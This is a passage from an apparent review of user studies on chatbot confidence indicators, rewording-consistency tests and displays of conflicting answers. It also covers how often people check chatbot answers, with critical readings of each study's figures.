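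Each screenshot had one of six designs: no indicator, a label, a label in its own chat bubble, a percentage, source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence. The researchers assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so the experiment shows how people respond to the display itself.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 on average, and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. The difference is statistically significant but small, about a sixth of the typical variation between people. Right and wrong answers differed by almost the same amount, averaging 3.77 and 3.62. The arbitrary label therefore affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, which is more a sign that the errors were hard to spot than that the label had a strong effect.

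*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in people's confidence in their own decisions. On a seven-point scale, their confidence was about 0.25 points higher when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only about 0.14 points higher when the AI's advice was right than when it was wrong.

The design of the indicator mattered less than the interviews suggested. Most interviewees had preferred percentages, but before people knew whether the answer was right, they showed the most trust with labels and the least with percentages. The differences between designs were small and disappeared once the researchers revealed the correct answer. People's trust then depended mostly on whether the chatbot had been right.

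These results reflect people's impressions of an answer, since nobody had to act on it, check it or see a second one from the same chatbot. Ratings after a single screenshot also can't show whether people would learn, over weeks, that an indicator was reliable. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators had less effect on medical questions, but they found no significant difference between topics in the effect of high and low confidence.

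### Why a confident error costs more trust

On average, trust fell by 1.42 points when people learned that the chatbot was wrong and rose by 0.45 when they learned that it was right. Across right and wrong answers together, trust fell more after a high-confidence display (0.57 points) than after a low-confidence one (0.41).

Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge a high-confidence error harshly because the indicator led them to expect a correct answer. The interviews support this explanation. One person said of an imagined low-confidence mistake, "at least I understood that it was low confidence and it was incorrect". Another, asked to imagine a high-confidence mistake, expected to be very angry and to stop using AI.

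Another, simpler explanation for part of the result is that high-confidence displays had made people's first impressions more favourable, so their trust had further to fall. If everyone's trust ended at the same low level after an error, those who started higher would show a bigger drop even if they didn't judge the error more harshly. The published averages don't show how much of the difference comes from this.

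The paper suggests that cautious indicators may be safer, since interviewees found a low-confidence correct answer confusing but acceptable. This is reasonable advice for keeping users' trust, but it leaves out the harm of rejecting right answers, which is large when a chatbot is usually accurate. All participants in the experiment also learned immediately whether the chatbot was correct. A real traveller who gets a confident wrong answer may never find out that it was wrong, and so may never lose trust in the chatbot.

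### Scores on answers, reasoning steps and words

Villavicencio and colleagues measured what people did with the scores. They recruited 192 Americans, nearly all with degrees and experience using language models, to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong, and could click links in the answers or search the web.

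One group saw no scores. A second saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw less probable words shaded in red.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
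| Scores on reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

These figures come from the paper's text, which sometimes differs from its tables. In the group without scores, for example, people agreed with wrong answers 51.7% of the time according to the text and 47.2% according to a table. The main comparisons between groups are probably sound, but the breakdowns by right and wrong answers are only rough guides.

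Shading individual words, the most detailed display, made people agree with the AI more often. According to the text, agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% on right answers and from 51.7% to 57.3% on wrong ones. Because half of the answers were wrong, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy didn't improve. If a chatbot were right 90% of the time, the same changes would add about five correct decisions per 100 questions, but only because people followed the chatbot more often. They would be no better at spotting its errors.

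Bo and colleagues found the opposite on law-school logic questions, where colouring uncertain words made people less likely to follow both good and bad advice. The two experiments differed in many ways, so the reason isn't clear. The model's high word probabilities may have left most of the text unshaded, and the medical readers may have taken that as reassurance. Some participants said the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise".

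Scores on reasoning steps had a different effect. People with the diagram clicked on a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without scores, and searched the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own answers, even though they checked less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence, but the model had written and scored the arguments itself, so the scores weren't independent evidence. The size of the fall in clicks is uncertain because the paper's text also splits the 31.8% by whether the AI was right, giving rates of 11.8% and 20.4%, which are both too low to average 31.8%.

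More checking might not have helped on these questions. One participant reported searching carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and the researchers deliberately left its scores uncalibrated to match what a real chatbot might show. The scores for whole answers and reasoning steps were the model's own estimates, which tend to be too high. Better-calibrated scores might have improved decisions. The displays also differed in format (one was a bar, another a diagram and another coloured text) as well as in level of detail. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if a developer put an agreement count on each reasoning step or shaded only the words that changed between rewordings.

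### What a highlight should point to

Highlights can help if they mark something the user needs to change. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 30 programmers at a large technology company each corrected three short programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022. They corrected one without highlights, one with highlights on words that Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on code that needed editing.

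To find the code that needed editing, the researchers had six other programmers correct each program, then highlighted whatever at least four of them had changed. They kept the amount of highlighting about equal, with 203 characters marked this way and 205 marked by probability.

| Highlights | Minutes per program (limit 10) | Automatic tests passed | Highlighted code left unchanged | The same code left unchanged without highlights |
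|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 38% | – | – |
| Low-probability words | 9.6 | 30% | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Code likely to need editing | 8.6 | 50% | 35.3% | 53.5% |

Programmers worked significantly faster with the edit highlights than with the probability highlights. The differences in tests passed were large but could be due to chance in such a small study. The last two columns show that people would often have changed the code marked by the edit highlights anyway, and that the highlights made them change it more often. They largely ignored the probability highlights, which often fell on variable names and other places where Codex had several correct options.

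The edit highlights were much better than any chatbot could produce for a new question, because people had already corrected exactly the same code. A wording test has no such corrections to use, but it compares answers by meaning, so it doesn't flag a mere choice between synonyms, whereas word probabilities can.

Even these near-ideal highlights couldn't mark missing code. One program mishandled a special case, though no existing line was wrong. Three of the nine people who worked on it with edit highlights submitted it with that flaw, compared with five of the 21 who had other highlights or none. That difference is too small to attribute to the highlights. But several participants said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted".

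### False precision in an agreement count

None of these experiments showed people how often an answer stayed the same when the question was reworded. The closest example is RELIC, Cheng and colleagues' system, which generated extra answers to the same request and put small bars above key facts to show how many of the other answers supported them. Ten people used it to check a short biography of the designer Don Featherstone.

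All ten participants said that the number of supporting answers was their most important cue, but they used it differently. Some wanted to delete any fact missing from most of the other answers, while one person kept minor details unless another answer contradicted them. Another accepted 1936 as Featherstone's birth year because more than half of the answers agreed. Two sensibly replaced the birthplace "Leominster, Massachusetts" with "Massachusetts", since all the alternatives were in the same state. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the bars led to better decisions than an ordinary chatbot would have.

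Ten rewordings are too few for an exact figure, but they can support a rougher one. If 70% of all possible rewordings of the power bank question get "Yes", a test of ten would find exactly seven "Yes" answers only about 27% of the time. If the system said "most rewordings agreed" for any count from six to nine, it would show that message about 82% of the time. The programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues also almost unanimously disliked exact numbers, and preferred broad levels of shading. Warren's interviewees mostly preferred percentages, but a percentage can seem more precise than a test of ten rewordings can support.

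It is also not always clear which answers agree. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025) compared automatic measures of consistency with users' ratings, and none of the measures matched the users' judgements. A program may count "allowed" and "allowed with airline approval" as the same answer, but they may be different advice to someone packing a suitcase. Counting matching answers is safest when the answers are short and factual, because there is less room to dispute whether they agree.

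A message such as "7 of 10 rewordings gave this answer" is better than "70% confident" because it at least describes what the system did. "Most rewordings gave this answer" is even better for most users, with the count available to anyone who wants it.

### When no mark looks like a check mark

One of Warren's interviewees thought that high confidence meant "you verified", which is not true of an ordinary confidence score. This mistake is easier to make with a wording test, because the system has checked whether the answer changes when the question is reworded. A model can still repeat the same error in every wording.

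In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how poorly agreement between answers exposes repeated errors. They collected wrong answers that a model had given 16 times out of 16 to the same question. Using the spread of the answers to tell these mistakes from right answers gave an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. For mistakes that varied, it was between 0.82 and 0.92. Larger models made far fewer of the varying mistakes but about as many of the repeated ones. Rewording the questions would have exposed some of the errors, but the researchers didn't do this, and the models they tested are now old. If the pattern holds for rewordings, though, checking for unanimous agreement will miss a growing share of the remaining mistakes as models get larger.

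A second model can help catch mistakes that the first one repeats. The larger Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a mistake. A system that found ten matching answers could query another model before reassuring the user, although two models can agree and both be wrong.

If users treat every unmarked answer as safe, a warning can reduce the number of errors they find. In the earlier example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and the alarm flags 150, including 60 of the 100 wrong ones. Suppose a user without the alarm checks 30% of answers at random, and a check always exposes an error. The user checks 300 answers and finds 30 errors. With the alarm, the user might check only flagged answers and so miss all 40 unmarked errors. Checking half of the flagged answers would still find 30 errors, with only 75 checks, but checking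 a third of them would find only 20.

Users can safely check unmarked answers less carefully only if they take the marked ones seriously, and even then the marks save effort more reliably than they prevent mistakes. When the rewordings all produce the same answer, a system can show nothing instead of a green tick or "10 of 10", which makes users less likely to assume the answer is right. Some will still assume it, as the programmers who trusted unhighlighted code did. A short note in the settings or the first warning could explain that an answer without a mark may still be wrong.

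When rewording a question changes the answer, a number may not be enough to make users act. A participant in the RELIC study said that the number of supporting answers "only makes sense when I can check the corresponding sentences". The traveller who sees only "7 of 10" doesn't know that the other three answers were about cabin bags.

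## Showing users answers that disagree

A system that gets conflicting answers to a question can show them to the user instead of describing the conflict in a warning. No published experiment seems to have done this with answers to paraphrases of a question, or to have told users that an answer depended on their wording. The tool by Hedderich and colleagues comes close because it compares the outputs of two prompts, but it is for people who write prompts. Cheng and colleagues, who built RELIC, only suggest comparing answers to similar prompts in future work. The available experiments showed people other kinds of disagreement, so they are indirect evidence about how users would respond to a warning about wording.

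### Three kinds of visible disagreement

The traveller with the power bank could see a contradiction in three places.

| Where the disagreement is | What the traveller sees | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Within one answer | "Yes, you can check it. Airlines require power banks to travel in the cabin." | At least one of the statements is false |
| Between repeats of the same question | "Yes" the first time, "No" the second | The answer varies by chance |
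| Between rewordings | "Yes" to "Can I pack…?" and "No" to "Do airlines let passengers…?" | The answer varies because of wording, chance or both |

A careful reader can catch a contradiction within one answer without help, but the other two show up only when the user or the system asks again.

Rewordings also give the user two questions to compare. That could help if the questions mean different things, because the user can pick the one they meant. But it could mislead a user into deciding that one wording was "better" and trusting its answer. An experiment could test this by showing all participants the same two conflicting answers, and telling half that the system had repeated the question and the other half that it had reworded it.

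### Reading one, two or three passages

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) first examined how ChatGPT's answers differ. They asked it each of 20 questions twice, then followed one answer with a paraphrase of the question and the other with "Is it a correct answer?", which gave them 60 pairs of answers. Some pairs had different main answers. Others had the same main answer but more details, different details or fuller details. The most common difference was only in phrasing. Users shown two unedited answers side by side would therefore often search for a conflict that wasn't there.

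These pairs don't isolate the effect of wording, because each paraphrase came after the first answer in the same conversation. In the main experiment, 252 people in the United States and Britain instead read edited passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants first gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages and answered three questions about them, without looking anything up. Fourteen groups of 18 covered every combination and order of right and wrong passages.

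People who read conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable, by about 0.16 standard deviations after statistical adjustment. Their average comprehension scores were similar to everyone else's, but after adjustment, conflict appeared to raise comprehension by about 0.13 standard deviations. The gain was significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. It came from the question about the main answer and one about a detail that differed between passages. Conflict made no significant difference on a question about a detail that all the passages shared. Several participants reported that the disagreement made them stop and think.

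The comprehension result is weaker than it sounds. Scores rose with the share of correct passages, so they partly measure whether people ended up with the right country rather than whether they understood the text. The adjustment is also doubtful, because the analysis included both conflict and the share of correct passages. Passages conflict exactly when some are right and some are wrong, so the analysis can't cleanly separate the two effects.

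Lee and colleagues also resampled their data to simulate AI systems that were right between 50% and 98% of the time. At every accuracy level, comprehension was better with two passages than with one, and worse with three. They suggest that people who read three may have skimmed. The advantage of two passages grew as the AI became more accurate, but conflict between passages can't explain much of that growth, because two answers that are each independently right 98% of the time conflict in only about 4% of cases. Most of the benefit at 98% accuracy must come from reading a second passage that agrees with the first, or from chance differences between small groups.

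One recommendation is to show a single answer when a model is more than 90% accurate and two answers when it is less accurate. Asking the model the same question in different words allows a more precise rule, which is to show a second answer only when it contradicts the first.

### Fewer people switched, whether the AI was right or wrong

The same experiment recorded whether people switched from their own first answer to the AI's. When three passages conflicted, Lee and colleagues counted the majority answer as the AI's. The table combines their groups.

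| Passages | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Switched from the right answer to the AI's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When the AI was consistently wrong, all but one of the people who had started with the right country switched away from it. A dissenting passage reduced this overreliance, but it increased underreliance by nearly the same amount by discouraging people who would have been right to switch. The same would happen if people had simply become warier of everything.

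The groups are too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two columns. The table also leaves out people who read one right and one wrong passage, since they had no majority to follow. This omission is a drawback because showing two conflicting answers is the simplest way to warn users that an answer depends on wording.

### Contradictions within an answer

Sunnie Kim, who led the medical experiment on hedges, also led a study of answers that contradict themselves, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The study gave 308 Americans eight hard factual questions with two possible answers each. Participants saw responses from a fictional AI called Theta, half of them wrong. Only some responses included an explanation.

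ChatGPT had written the explanations, and three of the 12 that supported wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, the stated share of South Americans living in Brazil was more than two thirds, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Readers who divided the two figures would have found that the share was about half.

Participants accepted the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it wasn't. With no explanation, they accepted about 73% of wrong answers, so the inconsistency did little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect. The researchers had expected most people to be able to notice that the inconsistent explanation refuted the answer. A message that pointed to the conflicting figures might have helped more.

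Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so something else about those questions could account for part of the difference. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also have rejected right answers if the explanations had been contradictory.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) later filled that gap in the second study of *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, a paper mainly about how short videos about language models change people's beliefs about them. In that study, 604 people answered questions from the same set. This time the researchers had GPT-4o write contradictions into explanations for both right and wrong answers. They told it to put each contradiction in the middle of the paragraph, where a careful reader would notice it but someone skimming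 would not.

| | Consistent explanation | Contradictory explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 85.2% | 62.3% |
| Answered correctly | 45.1% | 44.9% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–7) | 5.24 | 4.68 |
| Rating of the AI's justification (1–7) | 5.42 | 4.20 |
| Had a follow-up question | 22.0% | 43.4% |
| Time per question | 57 seconds | 77 seconds |

Showing people contradictory answers changed almost every outcome except how often they were right. The paper's main text lists accuracy among the effects, but the detailed results in its appendix show no difference (p = 0.90).

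Half of the AI's answers were right, so similar changes on right and wrong answers cancelled out, as they did with the shaded words. Contradictions improved accuracy in the earlier experiment because they appeared only in wrong answers.

The alarm in the earlier example flagged 150 answers, 60 of them wrong. Suppose each question had two options, and showing a conflicting answer lowered users' agreement with the flagged answers from 85% to 62%, as the contradictions did. Users would then make about 79 correct decisions on those answers, down from about 86. If people have to decide on the spot, and seeing a conflicting answer lowers their agreement with right and wrong answers equally, showing it helps only when more than half of the flagged answers are wrong.

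The extra time and the follow-up questions are more encouraging. People who saw a contradiction were twice as likely to want to ask the AI something else, but they received no reply in the experiment. A real user could continue the conversation or look for a source, so the disagreement might still lead to a better decision.

### Comparing long answers claim by claim

Long answers are much harder to compare than "yes" and "no". Before building RELIC, Cheng and colleagues watched five people try to answer factual questions by generating several responses in an ordinary interface. Nobody generated more than five responses per question. One participant would have looked at only three even if given ten, and another complained of having to go back and forth and memorise everything.

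RELIC does most of the comparison automatically:

1. The model responds to the same request many times (20 in the published example), and the system displays one of the responses.
2. A language model splits the displayed response into single claims, such as "Rodrigo Hernández is Spanish".
3. It turns each claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?"
4. A question-answering program looks for the reply in each of the other responses.
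5. A further model groups replies that mean the same thing, and judges whether each group supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

The bars above key facts show the result, with blue for support and orange for contradiction. Clicking a bar lists the alternatives, with links to the sentences they came from. Users can also select any other phrase to check, or edit the text and see how the bars change.

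A developer could adapt RELIC to test the effect of wording by replacing the repeated requests in the first step with paraphrases and keeping the rest. The adapted version would still miss anything that only the other responses mention, because RELIC takes all its claims from the displayed response. If several answers told the traveller to check the airline's own limit on power banks and the displayed one didn't, the traveller wouldn't see that advice.

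All ten people in the user study said they would never deliberately ask an ordinary chatbot a question several times and compare the responses. They were more willing to look at alternatives in RELIC. On a seven-point scale, they rated RELIC an average of 5.7 for ease of use but 4.6 for their confidence in using it.

Some participants' habits suggest how a display like this could go wrong. One participant enjoyed editing the text and "felt comfortable when seeing all orange bars turn into blue". Editing this way produces text that the model's other responses support, but that text may still be false. Another participant kept the phrase "after much trial and error" because it made sense, although no other response supported it. Three participants wanted evidence from outside the model, and one of them had seen models make errors confidently.

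RELIC's study had no comparison group, but *PaperTrail* (2026) compared a related interface, which links claims in answers about academic research to evidence for them, with a simpler one. Twenty-six people used both for a writing task. They trusted the model less with the detailed interface, by a medium-sized margin, but how much they relied on the model and how confident they were did not differ significantly. One possible explanation in the paper is that learning an unfamiliar interface in limited time distracted people from editing their text. The sample was small, and the interface didn't compare the model's answers with one another. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a detailed display will change what people do.

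### Choosing the answer they like

When people see two answers and can't check either, they have to choose on other grounds. In the Nobel experiment, some participants chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent. Others chose the one that matched what they already believed, and one thought that a passage "could be correct" because it agreed with their first answer. The traveller has a reason to prefer "Yes", because it means they can leave the suitcase as it is.

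However, people don't always look for agreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose which AI adviser to ask about dilemmas that involved their values. They most often chose one that shared their reasons but recommended a different decision (40%), followed by one that shared both their reasons and their decision (31%) and one that shared only their decision (29%). This gives modest reason for optimism, but choosing whom to consult is different from choosing which answer to act on, and the dilemmas had no correct answers, unlike the traveller's question.

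The order of the answers may matter too. Lee and colleagues found that people did worse on the question about the main answer when the first passage they read was wrong. A chatbot that shows its original answer first and adds the conflicting one later may therefore lead users to favor the original just because they read it first. Showing both at once, with a line stating how they differ, would reduce this problem, but the chatbot would have to finish its test before replying.

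### Treating a majority as proof

Showing people three answers can lead them to choose the most common one. One participant in the Nobel experiment wrote, "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages," but Germany was wrong. Lee and colleagues concluded that most people who saw three passages followed the majority and ignored a correct passage when it was outnumbered.

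*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) warns that panels of different AI advisers can pressure people to conform, and recommends designing them to manage that pressure. A single chatbot can also reassure people by repeating itself. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions and then try the same questions again with follow-up prompts. People became more confident on 19 of 47 questions, though they changed their answer on only three. One reason they gave was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

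Taking a majority vote would make the traveller more likely to get a wrong answer. Seven in ten rewordings get the wrong answer, so the majority of three randomly chosen answers would be wrong about 78% of the time, compared with 70% for a single answer.

One way to avoid this is to show one answer from each side. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest grouping the outputs by answer and showing a passage for each of the two most common answers, along with the share of outputs that support it. Users can see from the share when the split is nine to one, but including it also reintroduces the vote and the false precision of an agreement count. Without the share, every split looks even. For a short factual question whose answer is easy to check, an apparent tie is probably the safer mistake, because users aren't given a winner to accept.

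### Whether doubt spreads to other answers

A visible contradiction might also make people give up on the system. After reading two conflicting passages, one participant in the Nobel experiment wrote of the AI, "You can't trust it to give you a real answer." Most participants who commented on a conflict took it as a sign that the AI didn't understand the information, though some still found its reasoning sound. The experiment ended after one question, so it didn't test whether participants would believe the AI's next answer.

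The experiment by Chen and colleagues found no sign that contradictory responses made people reject the others. Each person saw eight responses, half of them contradictory, and agreed with 85% of the consistent ones. In the earlier experiment, where contradictions were rare, people agreed with about 80% of comparable responses. The comparison is limited because the studies had different participants and took place a year apart.

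How people react may depend on why they think the answers disagree. Some participants in the Nobel experiment thought that the AI had retrieved wrong information or been confused by conflicting sources. Few people would guess that chance plays a part. One of Chen and colleagues' videos presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. People who watched it agreed with 87% of the consistent responses but only 57% of the contradictory ones. Across all groups, people agreed with 62% of the contradictory responses.

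The video therefore made people more sensitive to contradictions without making them rely less on the AI overall. Few users would watch a five-minute video before asking a question, but a wording warning could include a short explanation, such as "The model writes a new answer each time, and small changes in wording can change the answer." Nobody has tested whether an explanation this short would have the same effect.

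## Whether users check the answer

A warning about wording can only give the user a reason to check the answer, and the check may not expose a mistake. Surveys, experiments and records of real conversations give different impressions of how often people check, largely because they count different things.

### What people say they do

In May 2025, before their experiment with chatbot screenshots, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they checked some answers but not all, 3.9% said they never checked, and 1.4% said they always did.

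The researchers listed seven ways of checking and asked how often people used each one, from "never" to "always", so the 94.7% presumably includes people who rarely look anything up as well as people who look up nearly everything. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume an answer is accurate until proven otherwise, which doesn't suggest a habit of careful checking.

Users most often checked answers by looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people online had said. They were least likely to ask the AI for a confidence rating or compare answers from several chatbots. Telling users to compare answers therefore means asking them to do something few already do. They have less to do if the system compares the answers itself and shows them the conflict.

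The survey didn't list asking the same chatbot again in different words, the check most like a wording test, so there is no figure for how many users do it. It is probably rare, given how firmly the RELIC participants ruled it out.

### What people do when researchers can watch

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded which web pages 199 people opened while answering six hard factual questions. Each question came with four options and an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on the other three. Participants could click a button to open a Google search, or use any other source.

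Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites (not chatbots or AI summaries) for all six questions, and 63 never opened one. Only 54 people, or 27%, used websites for some questions and not others, although nearly everyone in the survey said they checked selectively. Both results can be true, because six quiz questions are a small part of anyone's chatbot use and the search button invited people to check. But they suggest that checking depends more on the person than on the answer. The statistical analysis also showed very large differences between people in whether they checked, but almost none between questions.

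People were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. This is the most encouraging result for a wording warning, because a warning could direct people to the answers that most need checking. It is unknown whether a warning would get the 63 people who opened no websites to check. For the 82 who checked everything, it might only save time.

Trust made a large difference to how people checked answers. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open websites or other AI tools, but more likely to send further messages to the same chatbot. So the people most inclined to accept a wrong answer also preferred to check it with the chatbot that gave it, which could easily repeat the error. The researchers measured trust after the quiz, so some of the link may reflect what people found while checking.

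People also opened more websites when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. A warning about wording might encourage that belief, but people who held it were more likely to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. They rated the difficulty after answering, so in some cases a confusing search may have led them to think the question was too hard.

People who consulted other AI tools got more questions right, while opening websites had no clear link with accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that a second AI tool may be a good alternative to web search, but their further analysis weakens the case. People who generally used other AI tools were more accurate, but individuals did no better on the questions where they used these tools more than usual. Something else about the people who used them could therefore explain their higher scores.

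Web search was also unusually unreliable for this quiz. The researchers chose questions on which popular pages mislead, and they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search would often have seemed to confirm the mistake. A search should do better on a question with one obvious authority, such as an airline's baggage rules. Many people also dropped out when they learned that they had to install tracking software, so those who stayed may not be typical.

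### Links that few people open

Every chatbot answer in that quiz included working links, but these links led to only 1% of the ordinary web pages people opened. People who wanted to check an answer mostly ran their own search.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) found that 12 undergraduates showed little interest in links even when their task was to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for a chatbot whose references were often inaccurate. Twelve students are too few to establish a general rate, and the mouse records would miss anyone who judged a source by its visible name.

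Extra information can make people open even fewer links, as it did when Villavicencio and colleagues added scores to reasoning steps. A warning that reports a test of ten rewordings might have the same effect if users mistake the test for outside evidence.

### Whether a hedge sends people to the source

*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, workshop paper, November 2025) tested whether a hedge would make people look at a citation. The six participants in this pilot study read chatbot answers to obscure trivia questions and decided whether to adopt each one. Half of the answers began with "I'm not sure". Half of all the answers had a source that supported them, and the rest had a real web page about something unrelated. Participants could click "View Source" but couldn't search elsewhere.

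The six participants opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. The difference is large, and checking the source is the behaviour that a wording warning most needs to change. But the sample was small, the participants were in a laboratory with a single button to press, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

| Source | Adopted without a hedge | Adopted with a hedge |
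|---|---|---|
| Supports the answer | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Unrelated to the answer | 60.0% | 50.0% |

Sohn and colleagues conclude that the hedge reduced adoption mainly when the source didn't match. Each cell of the table represents 60 answers, so the hedge reduced adoptions by four in the first row and by six in the second. The claim that people became more discerning depends on a difference of two answers.

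When people opened an answer's source, they adopted about 58% of the answers whose source matched and 16% of those whose source didn't. That difference seems sensible, but the published figures together imply that when people left the source unopened, they adopted practically every answer with an unrelated source and only about 60% of those with a matching one. Nobody could have told unopened sources apart, so chance or a reporting error has probably distorted some of the figures. The study also didn't measure whether the answers people adopted were right. Half of the chatbot's answers were, and an answer with an irrelevant citation can still be right.

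### What people do in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 chatbot answers and the message each user sent next. The conversations came from a collection of chats that users had shared publicly and a collection of ChatGPT sessions released with users' consent. A language model classified the users' messages. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation, and 28.7% of the time they visibly checked or challenged it.

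Biswas and Lin classed users as checking an answer if they asked for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?", and as challenging it if they disputed it or proposed a correction. They classed everything else as accepting, which only means that the user carried on without doing either.

Users checked and challenged answers slightly more often when the answers expressed uncertainty. The relative risk ratios, compared with accepting, were 1.10 for checking and 1.04 for challenging. Overall, there were close to 20 checks and 20 challenges for every 100 acceptances. If those were the rates for answers without uncertainty language, answers with it would get 22 checks and about 21 challenges for every 100 acceptances. Checks would rise from 14.3% to 15.4% of replies, or about one more per 100 answers.

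In technical help, uncertainty favoured checking more clearly. The ratio was 1.08 for checking and 0.86 for challenging, so the same 20 and 20 would become about 22 checks and 17 challenges. Biswas and Lin suggest that people fixing a technical problem may treat doubt as a reason to ask a diagnostic question. When people were looking for information, as the traveller with the power bank was, the ratio was 1.08 for both, so uncertainty didn't favour either.

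Answers that suggested checking had higher ratios, 1.23 for checking and 1.24 for challenging. This fits the idea that a warning should recommend an action, but none of these figures shows that the wording of an answer caused the reply. A model may express doubt or recommend a second source mostly on hard or disputed questions, which users would ask more about anyway. The analysis controlled for the topic, the model and the length of the answer, but not for how hard the question was. The program that detected uncertainty by matching phrases was right in only about 72% of a small sample.

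The 28.7% is not an estimate of how often people verify answers, because the transcripts don't show checks made outside the chat. A traveller who looks up the airline's rules, finds that the chatbot was right and returns with another question would count as accepting the answer. One who finds a mistake and never comes back wouldn't appear, because the data include only answers that got a reply. Asking "Are you sure?" also counts as checking, even though the user is only asking the same model again.

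Visible checks and challenges were concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged the answer in more than 70% of those exchanges. This resembles the split Yazan and colleagues found between people who always check and people who never do, although users can also ask more questions because a subject is difficult.

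A polished result may discourage checking. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. Users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when Claude had produced something such as code or a document. Anthropic points out that people may have run the code or shown the document to a colleague, which the conversation records would not show.

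### What each kind of check can catch

A warning that only tells users to "check this answer" leaves them to choose how, and that choice matters most when the model makes the same mistake however the question is worded.

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss | If the model repeats its error in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again in neutral words | An answer that followed a hint or varies easily | Which of two conflicting answers is right | It confirms the error |
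| Ask another model | A mistake peculiar to the first model | A mistake both models make | It helps only if the second model answers differently |
| Open a source | A claim that the source contradicts or doesn't mention | An error in the source, or a source about a slightly different question | It can expose the error, if the source is right and the user reads the relevant part |
| Ask an expert | A wrong fact, a missing condition or a badly framed question | Whatever the expert doesn't know or has out of date | It can expose the error, if the expert knows the subject |

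Asking again is quick, and rewording can remove a hint from the question. But it adds little if the warning appeared because a test of different wordings produced conflicting answers. The user already knows about the conflict, and another answer won't settle which is right. Asking again is more useful when the system shows only a general notice and nobody has tested the question.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that getting the same answer repeatedly can be weak evidence that it is right. Fifty-three students on a graduate computing course each wrote their own prompts and collected 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On a hard multiple-choice science test, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested the question.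 On average, only two or three students tested each question, and they probably varied the instructions more than the question itself. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, so its error rate is a poor guide to those of current models. But the result does show that errors can repeat even across prompts that different people wrote.

Users can also change a question's meaning when they reword it. The quiz question that participants in *The Decision to Verify* did worst on asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers' answer was 2009, in France. Estonia had created a legal basis for internet access in 2000, but without calling it a basic human right. A user who reworded the question to ask when a country first gave internet access a legal basis could get the correct answer, 2000, and think that the chatbot had contradicted itself.

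**Asking another model** can expose an error that the first one always makes, but models share more mistakes than chance would produce. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?*, an earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice tests, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. With three wrong options, random guesses would match a third of the time.

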